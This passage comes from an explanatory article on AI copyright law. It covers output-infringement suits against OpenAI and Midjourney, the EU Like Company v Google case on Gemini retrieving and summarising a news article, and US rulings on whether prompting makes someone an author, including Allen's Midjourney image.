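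The Times has also sought evidence from ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT. It first demanded 1.4 billion of them and later 20 million, which OpenAI made available under a court order after a process meant to remove personal details. According to OpenAI, the Times says the conversations might show people using ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall. That would weaken the claim that nobody uses ChatGPT this way, but it might not make OpenAI solely responsible, because a user trying to evade a paywall comes closer to provoking a copy than one who asks for a song's chorus.

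Sookman reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that a judge in the combined litigation against OpenAI confirmed in December 2025 that claims about infringing outputs can survive an early motion to dismiss. OpenAI points out that the court has dismissed other claims, most recently in August 2026. The company's main defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no decision on that defence.

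American law can also hold companies liable for helping others to infringe. In July 2026, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, argued against Disney and Warner Bros. that a service isn't liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that a recent Supreme Court ruling in favour of internet providers still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. Unlike an internet provider, which carries files that others supply, an image generator makes the picture with weights that its developer trained. The comparison with internet providers is therefore weakest when the user supplied only a character's name.

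### An article that arrived through the context

In the Munich case, the copied words came from the weights. *Like Company v Google* concerns text that software may have added to the model's context after training.

Like Company is a Hungarian publisher with a news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium by the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary in Hungarian. The prompt named the site, the singer and the plan for dolphins, but contained none of the article's text. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no pool. (One with those dimensions could hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

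Like Company sued under a right, related to copyright but separate from it, that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU how to apply the law. The Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) includes a question about who makes the copy when a user's instruction "matches" an article's text or "refers to" it. Naming an article tells the software where to look but, unlike pasting it in, does not supply the words. Google said in its defence that Gemini can show a modified version of an article if the user has already provided the original, but the dolphin prompt only referred to the article.

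Gemini can search the web while it prepares an answer and add what it finds to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* considers it almost certain that Gemini worked from the live website. The invented pool is some reason for doubt, because a model with the full article in its context would be less likely to make things up. But Gemini might have read only part of the article, or read all of it and embellished it. Google said that most of the answer was "hallucination", the usual term for made-up content.

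On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion, which distinguished retrieval from training. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* had criticised him for using the two terms interchangeably at the hearing, even though an answer drawn from the live web may have no connection to the training data.

Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also concluded that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, so the publisher's right wouldn't apply to it. Retrieval is an online use, whether or not the model was trained on the article, because the software fetches a particular article from the publisher's site to answer a user's question. The publisher can try to block the software, and the answer may replace a visit to the site, which depends on advertising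 revenue.

Anyone remains free to repeat facts. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), a press release on the opinion, says that infringement depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and on whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the user no longer needs to read the original.

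The provider is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. This test doesn't depend on how much the prompt influenced the answer. A company that builds a product to fetch and summarise news can't avoid responsibility just because each summary begins with a user's request. It is less clear who would be responsible if a user deliberately defeated good safeguards. The related question of who is responsible when someone asks for an actual copy of a protected work is very complex, according to the website IP Stars.

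Szpunar's opinion is more mixed for Google than the defeat presented in Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). Rijo reports that Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe. The made-up pool helps Google on this point, because an answer can't copy an article's expression in details the article never contained.

Szpunar also gave a partly provisional view on training. An EU exception allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. He thinks it generally permits training on protected works unless the owner has opted out. The Munich court held that the exception covers preparing training data but not memorising lyrics in the weights, and considered this so clear that it didn't ask the Court of Justice. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but they don't necessarily conflict, because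 a general permission to train might still leave room for a ban on models that can recite their training texts.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that using works for training involves reproducing them, and relies on a copyright exception to make this lawful. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) go further in the developers' favour in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google. They argue that training itself isn't reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing protected expression.

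Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the Court of Justice. Its judges have begun deliberating and will rule later. The Hungarian court will then decide the case.

### Six hundred prompts and no author

American copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the sole author of an image. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler claimed no creative part in the image, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

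In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users copyright in an AI's output, because prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas" (quoted in IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art*, 2026). Copyright protects the particular expression of an idea, and the report cites the unpredictability of AI outputs as a sign that users don't control that expression. Users can still own any of their own expression that remains visible in the output, as well as their creative arrangement or editing of it.

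Jason Allen is challenging this approach in a Colorado court. In 2022 he used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at a state fair. The US Copyright Office's brief in the case, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how he worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He chose one, asked for variations, picked one of those, and then retouched and enlarged it with other software. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he excluded the part that Midjourney had generated, but he refused.

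The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector may work hard but doesn't become the painter. The Office makes the same argument about text. A request for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style will produce something recognisable as that, but the technology determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line.

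Someone who gives instructions can be an author if the instructions determine the expression itself. The brief cites a case in which a man assembled maps and directed a printing firm in detail while it combined them. A court held that he could be the author because the printer only had to carry out his design. In another case, a woman who told programmers what their software should do was not an author, because she had described the program without writing any of it. The Office argues that Allen's position is like hers.

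Its evidence includes twelve pictures generated from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All showed a green ceramic owl, but the shape, shade and eyes varied. Midjourney warned users in its documentation that it would randomise anything they left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

These examples are convincing about short prompts but are weaker evidence about Allen's, which were presumably longer. He has declined to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. That also makes his own case harder to prove, since nobody can check how much of the picture his words specified.

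Allen objects that the Office holds AI users to a stricter standard than photographers, who get copyright even when chance affects the picture. The Office replies that photographers own only what reflects their own choices, such as pose, lighting and background. It adds that randomness alone doesn't prevent registration and only illustrates how much of the expression came from Midjourney.

That reply is better than the argument from unpredictability, because an output can be repeatable without the prompter having controlled it. If Midjourney removed the random element, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" would produce the same owl every time, but the user would have no more control over its eyes than before. Similarly, a user may get exactly the same poem twice from a language model at temperature zero without having chosen any of its lines.

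The number of attempts doesn't help Allen's claim much either. At four images a time, 624 prompts give 2,496 images. Choosing one supplies at most about 11 bits of information, roughly as much as choosing one word from a list of 2,500. Allen's revisions to the wording supplied more, and some may have been very specific, but the selection by itself can't have determined much of a detailed picture. A photographer who picks one frame from 2,496 supplies no more information by picking it, but has a stronger claim because of decisions made before taking the picture.

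The Office also says there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. It treats the case as applying only to systems of that period, because newer ones let people edit an image step by step in plain English. In these newer systems, an earlier choice can survive into the final picture. Someone who keeps the background, changes the colour of one dress and moves a lamp has a better claim to those elements than someone who repeatedly starts again.

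As of May 2026 the Colorado court had not ruled, according to IP & Media Law Updates. Two pages that follow the case, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* and the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, list filings up to January 2026 but no decision. Even a victory for Allen might not give him copyright in the whole image, because the case is about whether the Office acted arbitrarily. The judge could tell the Office to look at his contribution more closely.

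### What a longer prompt would change

Legal control is different from causal influence. The Munich court held the company that ran ChatGPT responsible for the lyrics, and Szpunar looks at the provider's business model and precautions. GEMA's prompt had a large effect on the answer, since another prompt would have produced a recipe or a piece of code. If responsibility followed that effect, GEMA would have been responsible for the lyrics. Holding the developer responsible makes practical sense because a developer, unlike someone who asks for a song, can remove repeated lyrics from the training data, pay for a licence or filter the answers.

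Copyright law can also hold both the developer and the user responsible, or neither. Both can be liable for the same lyrics, while an image made from a short prompt may have no author, since the developer doesn't automatically become the author when a court decides the user isn't one.

A long, specific prompt could change the result on both questions, depending on what it contains. Suppose a user pastes a protected article into a chatbot and asks it to correct the spelling. The user supplied the words, and the model needed only a general ability to copy and correct, so the argument for holding the user responsible is much stronger than in GEMA's case. If the pasted text is the user's own poem, the user remains its author after the chatbot improves the punctuation. This fits the Office's rule that human expression still visible in an output keeps its protection.

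A prompt can be just as long and contain nothing of the work, such as two pages of instructions designed to get a chatbot past its safeguards and make it recite a novel. Under the Munich court's exception, writing such a prompt could make the user responsible for the recitation. The user still wouldn't be the author of anything, and the novel would remain in the weights.

A lawsuit that Ankit Sahni filed in California in May 2026 may test what happens when the user supplies his own expression. Sahni gave an AI tool his photograph of a sunset and had it redraw the scene in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result. According to IP & Media Law Updates, his facts may be stronger than Allen's because the photograph is his own work and still perceptible in the final image. His choice of Van Gogh's style is closer to the kind of idea the Office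 refuses to protect. The brushstrokes came from neither the photograph nor the instruction, so Sahni may not get protection for them even if he wins it for the composition.
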